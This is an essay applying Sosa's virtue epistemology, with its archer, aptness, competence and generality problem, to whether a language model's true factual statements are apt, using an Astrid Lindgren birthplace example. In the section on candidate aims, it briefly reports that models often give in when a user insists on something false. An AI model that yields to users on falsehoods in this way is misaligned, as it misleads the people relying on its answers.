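# Apt performance and credit for the true outputs of language models

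## Sosa's archer and how a language model comes to state a fact

In the theory of knowledge, a performance is apt when it succeeds through the competence of whoever or whatever performs it. Ernest Sosa, a philosopher at Rutgers University, gave the term this sense and uses it to explain what knowledge is and why knowing something is better than being right by luck. His approach is called virtue epistemology because it assesses a belief by the abilities that produced it. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, he first sketched the approach in 1980 and added the comparison with archery in lectures in 2005, which grew into his book *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007).

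A language model is a program that continues text, and much of the text it produces states facts. People who rely on these statements usually want to know whether they are true, or how often the model gets such things right. Sosa's account adds the question of whether the model got a particular statement right because of whatever makes it reliable. Its overall reliability doesn't settle this, because a reliable model may be right on some occasion by accident, and a generally unreliable one may have a particular fact firmly stored.

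### The archer

Sosa's *Knowing full well* (2008) begins with performances in general. A heart performs well when it helps the blood circulate, a bridge when it withstands a storm, and a puppet when its hinges are smooth and its limbs respond. Sosa thinks it would be a stretch to call the puppet an agent, but he holds that we credit it, as we do the bridge, if its good performance comes in the right way from its own state and constitution.

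Credit here means attribution, not moral praise, so a murderer's shot may be an excellent shot. Credit also doesn't depend on the value of the aim. Someone who draws a large circle in the sand by his feet and fires into it has hit his target, even though the target is a silly one.

An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill.

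Suppose a beginner shuts her eyes, looses an arrow and hits the bull's-eye. Her shot is accurate but not adroit, much like the blazing ace that Sosa imagines a bad tennis player hitting. It isn't apt, because its accuracy isn't due to skill. Now suppose a good archer releases an arrow at an angle and speed that would take it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions, but a gust of wind pushes it wide. The shot is still adroit, because the gust doesn't change how skillfully it was released. But it isn't apt either, because it missed and so there is no success to attribute to skill.

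In Sosa's best-known case, one gust blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and a second happens to blow it back, so that it lands in the bull's-eye. The shot is both accurate and skillful, but Sosa denies that it is apt, because the archer's skill does not explain why the arrow hit the target. The shot manifests her competence (it displays it, as the breaking of a struck glass displays the glass's fragility), but the accuracy of the shot does not.

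Most readers share this verdict, but it is less clear what supports it. Greene, in *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, argues that the natural explanation, that a lucky event (the second gust) was one of the main causes of the hit, is incomplete. He imagines an archer who shoots down a long tunnel past two fans and knows that each has a 10% chance of switching on. The archer works out that shooting straight gives him an 82% chance of a hit, which combines an 81% chance that neither fan blows and a 1% chance that both blow and cancel each other out. If both fans do blow, the arrow's flight is much like the one in Sosa's case, with a lucky gust among its causes. Greene still credits the hit to the archer's skill, because the archer took that possibility into account when he chose how to shoot.

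If Greene is right, the arrow's path alone is not enough to establish whether a shot was apt. We also need to know what the performer was allowing for, and it is hard to say what "allowing for" would mean for a performer that is not clearly an agent.

### Knowledge as apt belief

Sosa treats belief as a kind of performance. A belief aims at truth, so it is accurate if true, adroit if the believer formed it competently, and apt if it is true because the believer formed it competently. Apt belief is the basic level of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, point out that he designed this notion to fit non-human animals too. Only reflective knowledge, a higher grade, requires a view of one's own abilities.

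Sosa's account answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about why knowledge is worth more than true opinion. A traveller with a true opinion about the way to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way. Sosa replies that any performance is better, as a performance, when it succeeds through competence rather than luck. The traveller who knows the way has therefore made a better attempt at the truth, however useful that truth turns out to be.

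The account also bears on Gettier cases, in which bad luck would normally have made a well-grounded belief false, but a second stroke of luck makes it true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Mary mistakes her brother-in-law for her husband and concludes that her husband is in the living room. She is right only because her husband is dozing there in another chair, out of her sight. Sosa means aptness to exclude this kind of luck. Mary formed her belief competently, but her competence does not explain why it is true, just as the archer's skill does not explain why the arrow hits the target after two gusts put it back on course.

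Sosa has since reworded his account to define animal knowledge as apt affirmation, as Greco explains in a review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations*. To affirm is to try to get a question right by saying yes or no to it. The change matters for machines because we can ask whether an affirmation succeeded through competence without first settling every question about the state of mind behind it. For language models, the neutral word is "statement", meaning an output that presents a proposition as true, whether or not the model believes anything.

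### Seat, shape and situation

All of this depends on the notion of competence. Sosa defined a competence in 2007 as a disposition with a basis in the agent that would, in appropriately normal conditions, ensure success or make it highly likely (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An agent therefore has a competence even when not using it. A competence also need not be infallible. Buhr and colleagues give the example of an archer whose competence consists in hitting the bull's-eye with a probability of one half whenever he aims at it.

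Sosa divides a competence into its seat, its shape and its situation. Carter's *De Minimis Normativism* quotes Sosa's example of driving. The seat is the underlying skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which the driver keeps even while asleep or drunk. The shape is the driver's present condition, such as being awake, sober and alert. The situation covers conditions outside the driver, such as the road surface and the light. Sosa calls the seat alone the innermost competence. The seat and the right shape together make up the inner competence, and the complete competence also requires the right situation.

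Buhr and colleagues use the archer to explain why drunkenness does not count as a loss of skill. A drunk archer may miss every time, but he still has the skill he acquired through long years of training, and he only has to sober up to shoot well again. A heavy wind, which is part of his situation, may also make him miss.

To test for the seat, one asks how reliably the performer would succeed if in proper shape and properly situated. Failure on an icy road is no evidence against a driver's skill. What counts as proper, and how much reliability is enough, varies from one kind of performance to another. Being well situated for golf requires a putter and the absence of floods, while salmon fishing requires neither. A basketball player who makes slightly under half of his free throws lacks the skill, but a baseball player who hits the ball at that rate is highly skilled. On Carter's reading of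 Sosa, what people care about in each domain sets these standards, so a competence depends partly on human interests even though its seat is a fact about the performer.

Aptness requires the complete competence. Carter imagines the basketball player Stephen Curry shooting free throws late into the night, until lactic acid has built up in his muscles and his form is no longer reliable. His skill is still seated in him, and he may sink the next shot, but the shot will not be apt because he is not in the shape that complete competence requires.

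### What a language model does

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one according to those probabilities. This step is called sampling. The program then adds the token to the end of the text and repeats the process on the longer text.

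The result of the computation depends on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training on an enormous body of text. In training, the program repeatedly receives a passage, computes probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually comes next. Each time, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. If many documents place Astrid Lindgren, the author of *Pippi Longstocking*, in Sweden, then weights that make "Sweden" likely after a phrase about her birthplace will predict those documents better. Training tends towards such weights without anyone entering facts one at a time. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every prompt.

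Predicting text is not quite the same as stating facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model given the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" assigns "Sweden" a probability of 0.6, "1907" a probability of 0.1 and "Stockholm" a probability of 0.1, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. "Sweden" and "1907" would both be true. "Stockholm" would be false, since she was born near Vimmerby, but it is a very ordinary continuation for a sentence about a Swedish writer. A program that always picks the most probable token will print "Sweden" every time, while one that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will print it in about six runs out of ten and something false in some of the others, even though the weights and the prompt stay the same.

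A model with this training alone may respond to a question with more questions, because that is how a page of exam questions continues. Developers therefore give most models that the public uses a second round of training. They supply examples of good answers and reward answers that people or automatic checks rate as helpful or correct. This changes the weights, and therefore the probabilities, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. If the training works, a correct answer also becomes more likely than a false one. After this training, the model still computes probabilities, and sampling still picks a token.

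### Three ways to arrive at "Sweden"

A language model correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a way to sort such completions by the process, or route, that produced them. At least three routes lead to this answer.

The model may have guessed. In that case, its weights hold nothing useful about Lindgren, but the wording of the prompt makes a place name likely, and sampling happens to pick the right one. Saynova and colleagues note that most openly available models could not, by default, abstain from answering, so a place name may well appear whether or not the weights hold the fact.

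Or the model may have used a heuristic based on surface cues. "Astrid Lindgren" sounds Swedish, and people with Swedish-sounding names are often from Sweden. The same heuristic would give "Sweden" for an invented person with a similar name and, unless something else in the weights overrode it, for the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who was born in Detroit.

The model may instead have recalled the fact. In exact fact recall, the answer comes from a stored link between the subject (Lindgren) and the relation in the prompt (place of birth).

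Every route produces the same output, so a reader who sees only "Sweden" cannot tell which one the model used. A high probability for that answer would not show this either, because a strong cue in the name can make a model as confident as a stored fact can.

Of the three, the guess resembles the beginner's bull's-eye. In an interview with Marshall, *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa says that a quiz-show contestant's sheer guess is far from an apt performance. But elsewhere he grants a minimal degree of aptness to a swimmer lost at sea who picks one of 360 directions at random, keeps to it and reaches land, because the swimmer at least does not go in circles. Buhr and colleagues find this concession puzzling, with good reason, since aptness was supposed to exclude luck. By Sosa's reasoning, though, a model that guesses a country when asked about a birthplace might also be minimally apt, because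 it at least gives the right kind of answer.

The heuristic is harder to classify. If it gives the right answer for most people with Swedish-sounding names, it looks like a disposition to succeed, and a person who reasoned this way about a stranger would be making a sensible bet. It may be a competence at stating where people were born, or only at matching names to countries, depending on how one describes the task and how much reliability one demands. Recall seems the safest candidate for a competence, but training would have stored a widely repeated mistake in the same way as a fact. To decide among the three, one would first have to establish whether a model's statements aim at truth at all, and then say what its competence is.

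## Whether a model's statements aim at truth

An attempt succeeds or fails only relative to an aim. An archer whose arrow lands in a tree behind the target has missed if she was shooting at the target, but not if she was shooting at the tree. So a model's true statement can be apt only if something makes truth its aim. This aim is usually obvious when a person answers a question, but less so with a model, because neither predicting text nor earning good ratings is quite the same as stating facts.

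If a model's statements don't aim at truth, the true ones are by-products. A heart makes a thumping sound as it pumps blood, and doctors find the sound useful, but a heart doesn't succeed at anything by thumping loudly. A model's true statements might likewise be regular and useful to people without being successes of the model.

### Aims without intentions

In *Telic Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa distinguishes intentional aims, which a performer has in mind, from functional aims, which come from what a thing is for and require no intention. He gives the example of our perceptual systems, which aim to represent our surroundings accurately without our intending it. He says the same of a large class of beliefs, which he calls functional beliefs. Schechter explains in *Aiming at Aptness* that, on Sosa's view, a functional aim may arise from the biological, psychological or sociological function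 of a performance. Sociological function matters for machines because it seems to allow for functions that people give to things.

Sosa credits a heart, a bridge and a puppet with good performances, although none of them has a mind. So even if a model has no intentions, its statements could still have an aim.

Sosa reserves the word "judgment" for affirming a proposition with the intention of getting the question right through competence. A quiz-show contestant who makes a sheer guess also tries to get the question right, so Sosa counts the guess as aimed at truth, but not as a judgment. A model whose statements had the function of being true would therefore also aim at truth, whether or not it had any competence. To make judgments in Sosa's sense, the model would need intentions. Schechter quotes Sosa's definition of an intention, which involves favouring some outcome and having at least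 a minimal plan for reaching it, where the favouring guides what one does.

Sosa works out his theory for intentional attempts and says that it generalises to functional aims. A review of *Performance Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a narrower description of the approach, in which believing and judging are performances "carried out by persons". Applying the theory to language models thus extends it, though the examples of the bridge and the puppet make the extension a natural one.

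In one respect, a model's statement is more like an archer's shot than a belief is. Chrisman (2017), in *Performance normativity and here-and-now doxastic agency*, points out that philosophers have traditionally thought of beliefs as states, and a state isn't directed at an end the way a shot is. A natural reply is to assess the forming of the belief instead. The difficulty hardly arises for a statement, because a statement is already an event.

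### Four candidates for the aim

The most literal candidate for a model's aim is predicting the next token. In training, success means matching the token that actually comes next. If the passage reads "Astrid Lindgren was born in 1907", predicting "Sweden" after "born in" counts as failure, although it is true that she was born there. If someone wrote on a web page that Napoleon was unusually short, predicting that false claim counts as success. Truth is a by-product here, although a very common one, since people write down many truths. This aim is also hard to apply when someone asks a finished model a question, because there is no original passage for the answer to match. One could say that the model aims to give the answer a typical text would have contained, but then repeating a popular mistake would count as success.

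Another candidate for the aim of a model's statements is reward in later training. What counts as success would then depend on what the ratings measure. If a program checks each answer against a list of correct ones, reward and truth nearly coincide. If people rate answers by how good they seem, a convincing falsehood may get a higher reward than a clumsy truth. *Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap* (Zharov, 2026) describes how models often give in when a user insists on something false, and traces this to training on human preferences. If reward were the aim, giving in would be a success, and so would a lucky guess wherever the scoring favours guessing. Truth would matter only where it helped the model get reward.

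Reward is probably the wrong kind of thing for a statement to aim at, because a model receives it during training and typically not in ordinary use. On one common view in the philosophy of biology, the heart's function is to pump because hearts that pumped helped their owners survive and reproduce. It doesn't follow that a heart aims at having descendants. Similarly, if training strengthened a disposition to answer "Sweden" because that answer was correct, then being correct is a plausible candidate for the disposition's function, and reward only explains how it came to have that function. A disposition that training strengthened because its answers sounded confident would have a different function.

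A third possibility is that designers give the model its aim. A company that offers a model as a way of finding things out gives it the function of answering correctly, much as a watchmaker gives a watch the function of telling the time. A true answer is then a success. The function changes with the request. If someone asks the same model for a story in which Astrid Lindgren grows up in Peru, "Peru" is not an error. The company will also want the answers to be brief and polite, but we can still assess whether they are correct.

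What if the designers want truth and the training in fact rewarded plausibility? Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar question about human beings, asking whether nature's purposes or our own set the standards for cognition. The watch suggests an answer for models. If a careless factory adjusts a watch so that it runs fast, the watch is still for telling the time, and it is bad at it. By the same reasoning, the designers' purpose fixes what the model's answers are for, and training determines how well the model does it. (How much of the credit for a true answer then belongs to the designers is a separate matter.)

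Finally, a model might have its own aim of giving true answers, meaning that something in it favours such answers and steers the output towards them. A true statement would then be a success in the fullest sense, and the model might even be capable of judgment. If the model's own aim were instead to agree with the user, its true statements would be by-products of that aim, though they would still be successes by the designers' standard.

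Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, deny that models aim at truth. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People use these tools for their own purposes, and in the same way language models perform our tasks, not their own. This is a strong case against the model itself having an aim. But the model still seems to have the function its designers gave it, because a tool that performs our tasks can perform them well or badly. Goddu and colleagues would resist this too, since they add that models do not really do anything. Yet if a bridge can perform well by standing up in a storm, it is hard to see why a program that turns questions into answers cannot perform in the same modest sense.

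Sosa's theory assesses an attempt by its own aim and takes that aim as given, so it does not choose among these candidates. This is also why he accepts that an assassin's shot can be fully apt. Schechter objects that representing the world correctly is a better aim than committing a perfect murder or building the third-largest ball of twine in the area, and that a theory of knowledge ought to explain why. The choice of aim has practical consequences for language models. A model may be highly competent at producing plausible text, and "Sweden" may be apt as a prediction but only lucky as a statement of fact. Anyone who calls an output apt therefore has to specify the aim. For answers to factual questions, truth is the natural choice because of the function that designers give the model.

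### The objection that models have no beliefs

Some philosophers would reject all of this because they deny that models have beliefs. Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief, so if a model has no beliefs, it has nothing of the right kind to be apt.

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that attributing human-like knowledge to language models is a category mistake. They use the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief and find that models meet none of its three conditions. They define belief as a mental stance of taking a proposition to be true, which they allow to humans and some animals but not to machines, because machines lack mental states. They find justification missing because the reasoning a model prints may outline how it formed an answer without showing that the answer is correct. They find truth missing because metrics such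 as predictive accuracy guide the output and the model does not track the facts. They propose the word "knowledgeS" for what models do have, a store of statistically correlated pieces of text.

Zharov reaches a similar conclusion from within virtue epistemology. He regards a model's weights as a system of statistical dependencies rather than beliefs. He points out that models contradict themselves when the context changes, and that a model may apologise when a user corrects an error, but the next user to ask the same question is just as likely to get the wrong answer. In his view, nothing in the model makes generating a truth better than generating a falsehood.

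The point about corrections seems the weaker of the two. It shows that a model with fixed weights does not learn from its conversations, but a person with severe amnesia may also lose today's corrections, and we would not deny that he has beliefs from before his illness. The contradictions are more troubling, because if a model answers "Sweden" to one wording of a question and "Norway" to another, it is unclear which, if either, it believes. But consistency is a matter of degree, and a model might be consistent about Lindgren but not about a minor novelist.

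The category-mistake argument applies more narrowly than its conclusion suggests. Krzanowski and Lipińska say that they do not examine alternatives to the traditional definition of knowledge. They grant that animals and machines could have knowledge under reliabilism, on which a belief may count as knowledge if a dependable process formed it. They set aside virtue epistemology because it would require redefining what it means for a system to be "virtuous". This worry is reasonable if virtue means good character, but Sosa's account requires only competence.

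Their point about prediction would also apply to human brains, which they describe as products of evolution, shaped to maximise survival while using little energy and not to give us ultimate knowledge of the cosmos. If being shaped for something other than truth were enough to stop a system from tracking truth, human brains would not track it either. But eyes help an animal survive partly by representing its surroundings accurately, and some part of a model might likewise help it predict text, or earn reward, by representing facts accurately. Finding out whether any part does requires looking inside models.

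### Functional belief

Sosa's functional beliefs are the obvious pattern for such a part, because on Schechter's account they are implicit, unintentional and outside the believer's direct control. A thermostat, to make a crude comparison, has an internal state that varies with the temperature of the room and turns the heating on. A model with functional beliefs would have internal states that vary with what is true, at least over some range of subjects, and that guide what it states.

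In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose four conditions for counting a representation in a model as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation is a pattern in the numbers the model computes between prompt and output. Suppose researchers find a pattern that seems to mark sentences as true. It is accurate if the sentences it marks are mostly true. Coherence requires, among other things, that it not mark both "Lindgren was born in Sweden" and "Lindgren was not born in Sweden" as true. It is uniform if the same pattern marks true sentences about chemistry and cookery as well as birthplaces. The model uses the pattern if the pattern affects the model's output.

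Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments that show the limits of relying on these criteria one at a time. Accuracy alone could mislead, because a pattern in a model could be accurate without affecting what the model does. Similarly, paint on a thermostat's casing might darken as the room warms. An observer could then read the temperature from the paint, even though it has no connection to the heating.

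Krzanowski and Lipińska reply that these conditions concern how a model functions internally and do not amount to justification. This is true, but it does little to weaken a case for functional belief in Sosa's sense. A more serious gap is that the four conditions describe how a pattern behaves but not what it is for. A tree's rings vary accurately with its age, but recording its age is not their function. To count as a functional belief, the pattern in the model would also need the function of being accurate. The comparison with natural selection suggests how it could acquire this function. If training preserved the pattern because accurate marking led to better answers, then accuracy is plausibly its function. Use matters to this argument because training could hardly have preserved a pattern for its effects on the output if it had none. So the case for functional belief in a given model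 would rest partly on measurements of the model and partly on its training history.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, start from abilities instead of belief. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", the ability to do certain things, and ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people have. They suggest that a model that produces appropriate outputs may have inferred the structure of the task, and that this structure may reflect things and processes in the real world. If so, a model could gain some worldly knowledge through its instrumental knowledge.

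In a letter replying to this proposal, Goddu and colleagues object that "instrumental knowledge" normally refers to what humans and other animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Prediction is a different ability. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall cycle through green, yellow and red can predict that green follows red without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing them. They argue that no amount of such prediction yields an understanding of what it is to make something happen.

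This is a good objection to crediting models with an understanding of causes, but it is weaker when applied to simple factual statements. A person who learns from an encyclopedia that Lindgren was born in Sweden also does so without intervening in anything. She does understand what birth and countries are, and perhaps a state must be connected to that sort of understanding to count as a belief. But a simple animal's eyes can have the function of representing its surroundings accurately even if the animal understands very little, and functional belief may require no more than such a function.

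### Motive and competence

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "virtue", which philosophers use in two ways. *On the Limits of Virtue Epistemology* distinguishes consequentialist and Aristotelian conceptions of intellectual virtue. A consequentialist virtue is a stable disposition or power to reliably acquire goods like true belief, while an Aristotelian virtue is a character trait directed at such goods. Sosa's competences are virtues in the consequentialist sense. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed the best-known Aristotelian theory. As Zharov presents her view, a virtue is a stable disposition to reach the truth by proper practices and from the right motives, so someone who reliably does the right thing for the wrong reasons lacks it.

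On a related question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Zagzebski among those who think that terms such as "knowledge" cannot be fully explained without normative vocabulary, and Sosa among those who think they can. The disagreement matters for machines because researchers can measure how reliably a model answers, but it is unclear what they would measure to detect a love of truth.

Zharov treats Sosa and Zagzebski as allies and then argues mostly from motive. Developers may train a model to print "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but he holds that this would only imitate honesty, since the behaviour would come from minimising error and not from valuing the truth. This is a serious point on Zagzebski's theory, but Sosa can accept it and still call the model's answers apt. Suppose a quiz contestant cares only about the prize money and remembers from school that Canberra is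 the capital of Australia. Her answer is true because of her competence, even though her motive is greed. Zharov also describes aptness as an outward mark of success, like a shot on target, and objects that in real knowledge the success must come from the subject's virtues. But Sosa calls being on target accuracy, and he calls a success apt only when it comes from the subject's virtues, in Sosa's sense of the word.

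The same ambiguity affects the most direct attempt to bring virtue epistemology to language models. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated several philosophical definitions of knowledge into terms that could apply to models. Their virtue-based version, v-knowledge, follows Zagzebski and is defined as true belief "motivated only by truthfulness". Aptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for v-knowledge. The greedy contestant's answer is apt, but truthfulness was not her motive. Mary, who mistook her brother-in-law for her husband, may have cared only about the truth, and her belief was true, but it was not apt. Zagzebski's full theory can exclude Mary's belief because it also requires the believer to reach the truth through virtue, a requirement the short formula omits.

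Fierro and colleagues also suggest protocols for testing models against definitions of knowledge. Testing for v-knowledge requires checking that an answer is true, finding out what led the model to give it, and ruling out influences other than truthfulness, such as a tendency to please the user. The word "only" in the definition makes this test very demanding. If later training rewarded politeness along with correctness, few of a model's answers would pass, and a scholar's answers would also fail if she hoped that being right would get her promoted. A test for aptness could tolerate mixed influences, since the tester would check whether the answer was true because of a stable disposition to get such facts right.

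The paper includes a survey of about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists. The virtue definition was favoured by 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists. The groups differed much more on whether language models know things. Among philosophers, 54% said that models do not and 11% that they do, while among computer scientists 31% said that they do not and 34% that they do. Since the two groups held similar views of the definition, their disagreement probably has more to do with what they think models are like. The virtue definition in the survey was the one about motive, so the results are little guide to how either group would judge aptness. The respondents also answered no later than 2024, before any of today's leading models existed. More reliable models might change the mind of someone who thinks that knowledge depends on competence, but they would not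 give someone who thinks that models lack the right motive any reason to reconsider.

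## What a model's competence is and where its limits are drawn

Even if a language model's statements aim at truth, a true statement is apt only if it comes from a competence. Sosa developed his three parts of a competence (seat, shape and situation) to describe archers and drivers, and it takes some work to decide what each would be in a machine.

### A self-driving car

Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, assesses the skill, shape and situation of a self-driving car whose task is to get from work to home safely. The car's skill comes from training on large amounts of camera and radar data, in simulators and on real streets. It is in good shape if it has fuel and no flat tyres, which its sensors can check. It can adapt to its situation because the training covered many kinds of traffic and weather. Anneborg concludes that the car is competent, that a safe journey home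 would be apt, and that machines can have knowledge at the first, animal level. He concludes that they do not reach the reflective level because the car would not consider whether it was wise to drive at all, which he suspects would require consciousness.

Anneborg's account of shape and situation is muddled. A sensor that detects a flat tyre helps in judging whether an attempt would succeed, but it isn't part of the car's shape, because the tyre is flat whether or not the sensor detects it. Rain is part of the situation, while learning to cope with it broadens the car's skill. A bigger problem is the step from driving to knowing. Anneborg relies on Sosa's view that knowing is a form of action, but it doesn't follow that every apt action is knowing. An apt free throw isn't knowledge, and neither is a safe drive home. A language model is a better test case because its outputs can be true or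 false.

### Where the model ends

The obvious place to locate a language model's competence is in its weights, which stay the same between prompts just as a driver keeps her skill while asleep. Weights are in one respect more stable than a skill, because they don't degrade with disuse, even after ten years on a disk. Kasirzadeh and McGeer point out in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* that the abilities of people and animals fade without practice, so a dog that nobody tells to sit will eventually lose the ability to sit on command.

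A model's weights cannot produce an answer on their own. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* describes what else is needed, including a program that cuts text into tokens and a procedure for sampling. Commercial products often add hidden instructions, filters and outside tools such as retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

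Harding and Sharadin think it is largely a matter of convention which components of a system belong to the model. They count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and whatever evaluators vary as a background condition. Since evaluators vary prompts and sampling, they identify a language model with its weights and architecture (the layout of the computation that uses the weights). They add that when the surrounding programs become especially complex, it makes sense to treat the whole as a new model.

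Under this rule, the seat of a competence depends on the claim being made. Suppose a set of weights gives the right birthplace for 15% of minor authors unaided and for 90% when a search engine supplies an encyclopedia article. A researcher comparing several sets of weights might switch the search engine on and off, which makes it a background condition. She would find that these weights are good at reading a birthplace off a page but bad at supplying one without it. A customer of a product that always searches has no reason to separate the weights from the search engine, and can say that the product is competent at stating where minor authors were born. Both are right as long as they don't attribute the 90% to the weights.

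One could also locate the seat of a competence in a part of the network. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a conception on which a model is capable of addition if it contains any circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) that can add, even if the circuit is never active. This requirement is weaker than Sosa's, because a circuit that no prompt could activate would not dispose the model to succeed at anything.

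### Shape and situation

Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, applies Sosa's scheme directly to language models. Sobriety and alertness don't apply to a model, so he takes good shape to mean correct configuration. He compares a model that mixes up fact and fiction to a drunk author who claims that something from his own novel really happened. He judges the situation mainly by the quality of the data. He thinks a model with good data and the right configuration can have complete competence within its domain, whether or not it is conscious.

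The drunk author is a useful comparison, but training data and retrieved data should be treated separately. When someone asks a question, the training text is gone and only its effect on the weights remains. Bad training data therefore damages the seat. A model trained on an encyclopedia full of errors is like a driver who had a bad instructor, and a better road won't help her. A false article that a search engine retrieves for the question is more like ice on the road, since the same weights may do well with a better article.

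The best candidate for a model's shape, or current condition, is the text already in its context, because its weights never change in use and only this text can carry anything over from earlier in a conversation. If a user has spent ten messages insisting that Astrid Lindgren was Norwegian, the model may answer "Norway", and a new conversation may be enough to bring back "Sweden", much as a night's sleep restores the drunk archer. Alcohol affects the archer's shape even though it comes from outside, so a misleading conversation can count as part of the model's shape too. Classing it as part of the situation instead would make little difference, because aptness requires both good shape and a good situation. The sampling setting is also part of shape, since random sampling can produce "Stockholm" even if the weights strongly favour "Sweden".

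A compressed copy of a model is a harder case. Operators often store each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose the copy gets some minor authors wrong that the original got right. It seems better to test the copy separately than to excuse these errors as a temporary lapse. The copy can't recover the lost digits the way the archer can sober up, and if weights identify a model, the copy is strictly a different model with its own seat. The errors do look like poor shape if we consider the operator, who can go back to the original file.

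The situation also includes the question. "Which Norwegian town was Astrid Lindgren born in?" is a bad question because she was born in Sweden, and a question about an election held after training ended is also bad. A wrong answer to either is weak evidence against a model's competence at stating facts. If we also exclude questions about obscure people because the training text hardly mentioned them, the claim that the model is competent should include that restriction. Similarly, an archer who insists that she is properly situated only ten paces from the target may well be competent at that distance, but her claim to competence should mention it.

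Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition, which is how likely it is to show itself in the right conditions, from its robustness, which is how wide the range of those conditions is. Their example is a dog that reliably sits on command, but only when its master gives the command. Similarly, a model that is nearly always right about famous people and seldom right about anyone else has a strong disposition that isn't very robust. That may be good enough for uses that mostly involve famous people.

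### The generality problem

Suppose a model correctly states where a minor author was born. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 birthplace questions, the model was right 70% of the time overall, 96% for famous people and 15% for obscure ones. Which of these rates is relevant to the answer about the minor author?

The process that produced the answer belongs to many types at once, such as answering a question, answering a question about a birthplace and answering a question about an obscure person. Each type has its own success rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the generality problem, and it is a standard objection to reliabilism. It also affects Sosa's account, because a competence is a disposition to succeed at some kind of attempt, and we have to know which kind.

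The overall score of 70% is the least informative figure here because it depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 1,000 questions, about 679 must have been on famous people, of which the model got 652 right, and 321 on obscure people, of which it got 48 right. With equal numbers of each, the same model would have scored 55.5%, and with nine famous people for every obscure one, almost 88%. The minor author belongs to the obscure group, so the relevant figure is the model's 15% accuracy on that group, not its 96% on famous people. This seems to imply that its answer about the author was probably luck.

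A model that is rarely right about obscure people may still, when it is right, usually be right because it had the fact. Suppose the weights hold the birthplaces of 34 out of 321 obscure people, and the model always gets these right. It guesses for the other 287, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right each time. It will then get about 48 answers right, 34 from stored facts and about 14 by guessing, so about 70% of its correct answers come from stored facts.

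*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training affects reasoning in language models, narrows the type to a single question. It defines capability by the probability that the model solves that question and sets a threshold for reliable success, partly to exclude lucky guesses. The threshold does exclude luck in sampling, but a model that answers "Sweden" for every Swedish-sounding name will still be right about Lindgren every time. And if the program always picks the most probable token, the success rate for a fixed prompt is either 0% or 100%, so every true answer counts as perfectly reliable.

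*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups test questions into "capability slices" that are alike in specified respects, and treats a capability as a stable pattern over one or more slices. A single wrong answer doesn't establish a weakness, because it might be due to ambiguous wording or a mistake by the program that reads the answers. Grouping questions this way avoids both extremes, but someone still has to choose how to group them. Questions about the minor author could be put in a slice by fame, nationality or century, and the model's success rate might be different for each. Knowing what the model is doing when it answers helps with that choice.

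### Would it succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In their sense, which doesn't assume that models have intentions, a model tries to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. More exactly, a model has an ability if there are some background conditions in which, across a range of suitable questions, its output is correct whenever it tries in this sense.

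They add the condition about trying because reliable success can be a coincidence. They imagine a man called Kevin who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries. Perhaps he has seen all of these vases before, with their labels, and remembers them. Or perhaps he is sorting the vases by their state of repair, and the forgeries happen to be in the worst condition. Either way, his record isn't evidence that he can detect forgeries.

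One proposed test of whether a model is trying is to change the input and check that the output changes when, and only when, the change is relevant. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but writing "plus" for the plus sign should not. If a user first instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question is, the answer is still correct, but it won't change when the numbers do, so the model isn't adding.

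The same test can separate recall from the heuristic in Lindgren's case. If the evaluator replaces "Astrid Lindgren" with "Charles Lindbergh", a model that uses only the sound of the name will still answer "Sweden". This helps with the generality problem because recall and the heuristic now count as different types even when they give the same answer. The solution is incomplete because the evaluator still chooses the range of questions. Harding and Sharadin accept this and say an auctioneer who deals only in vases that Kevin has seen could sensibly employ him to detect forgeries. Kevin has the ability in that job, though he lacks it in general.

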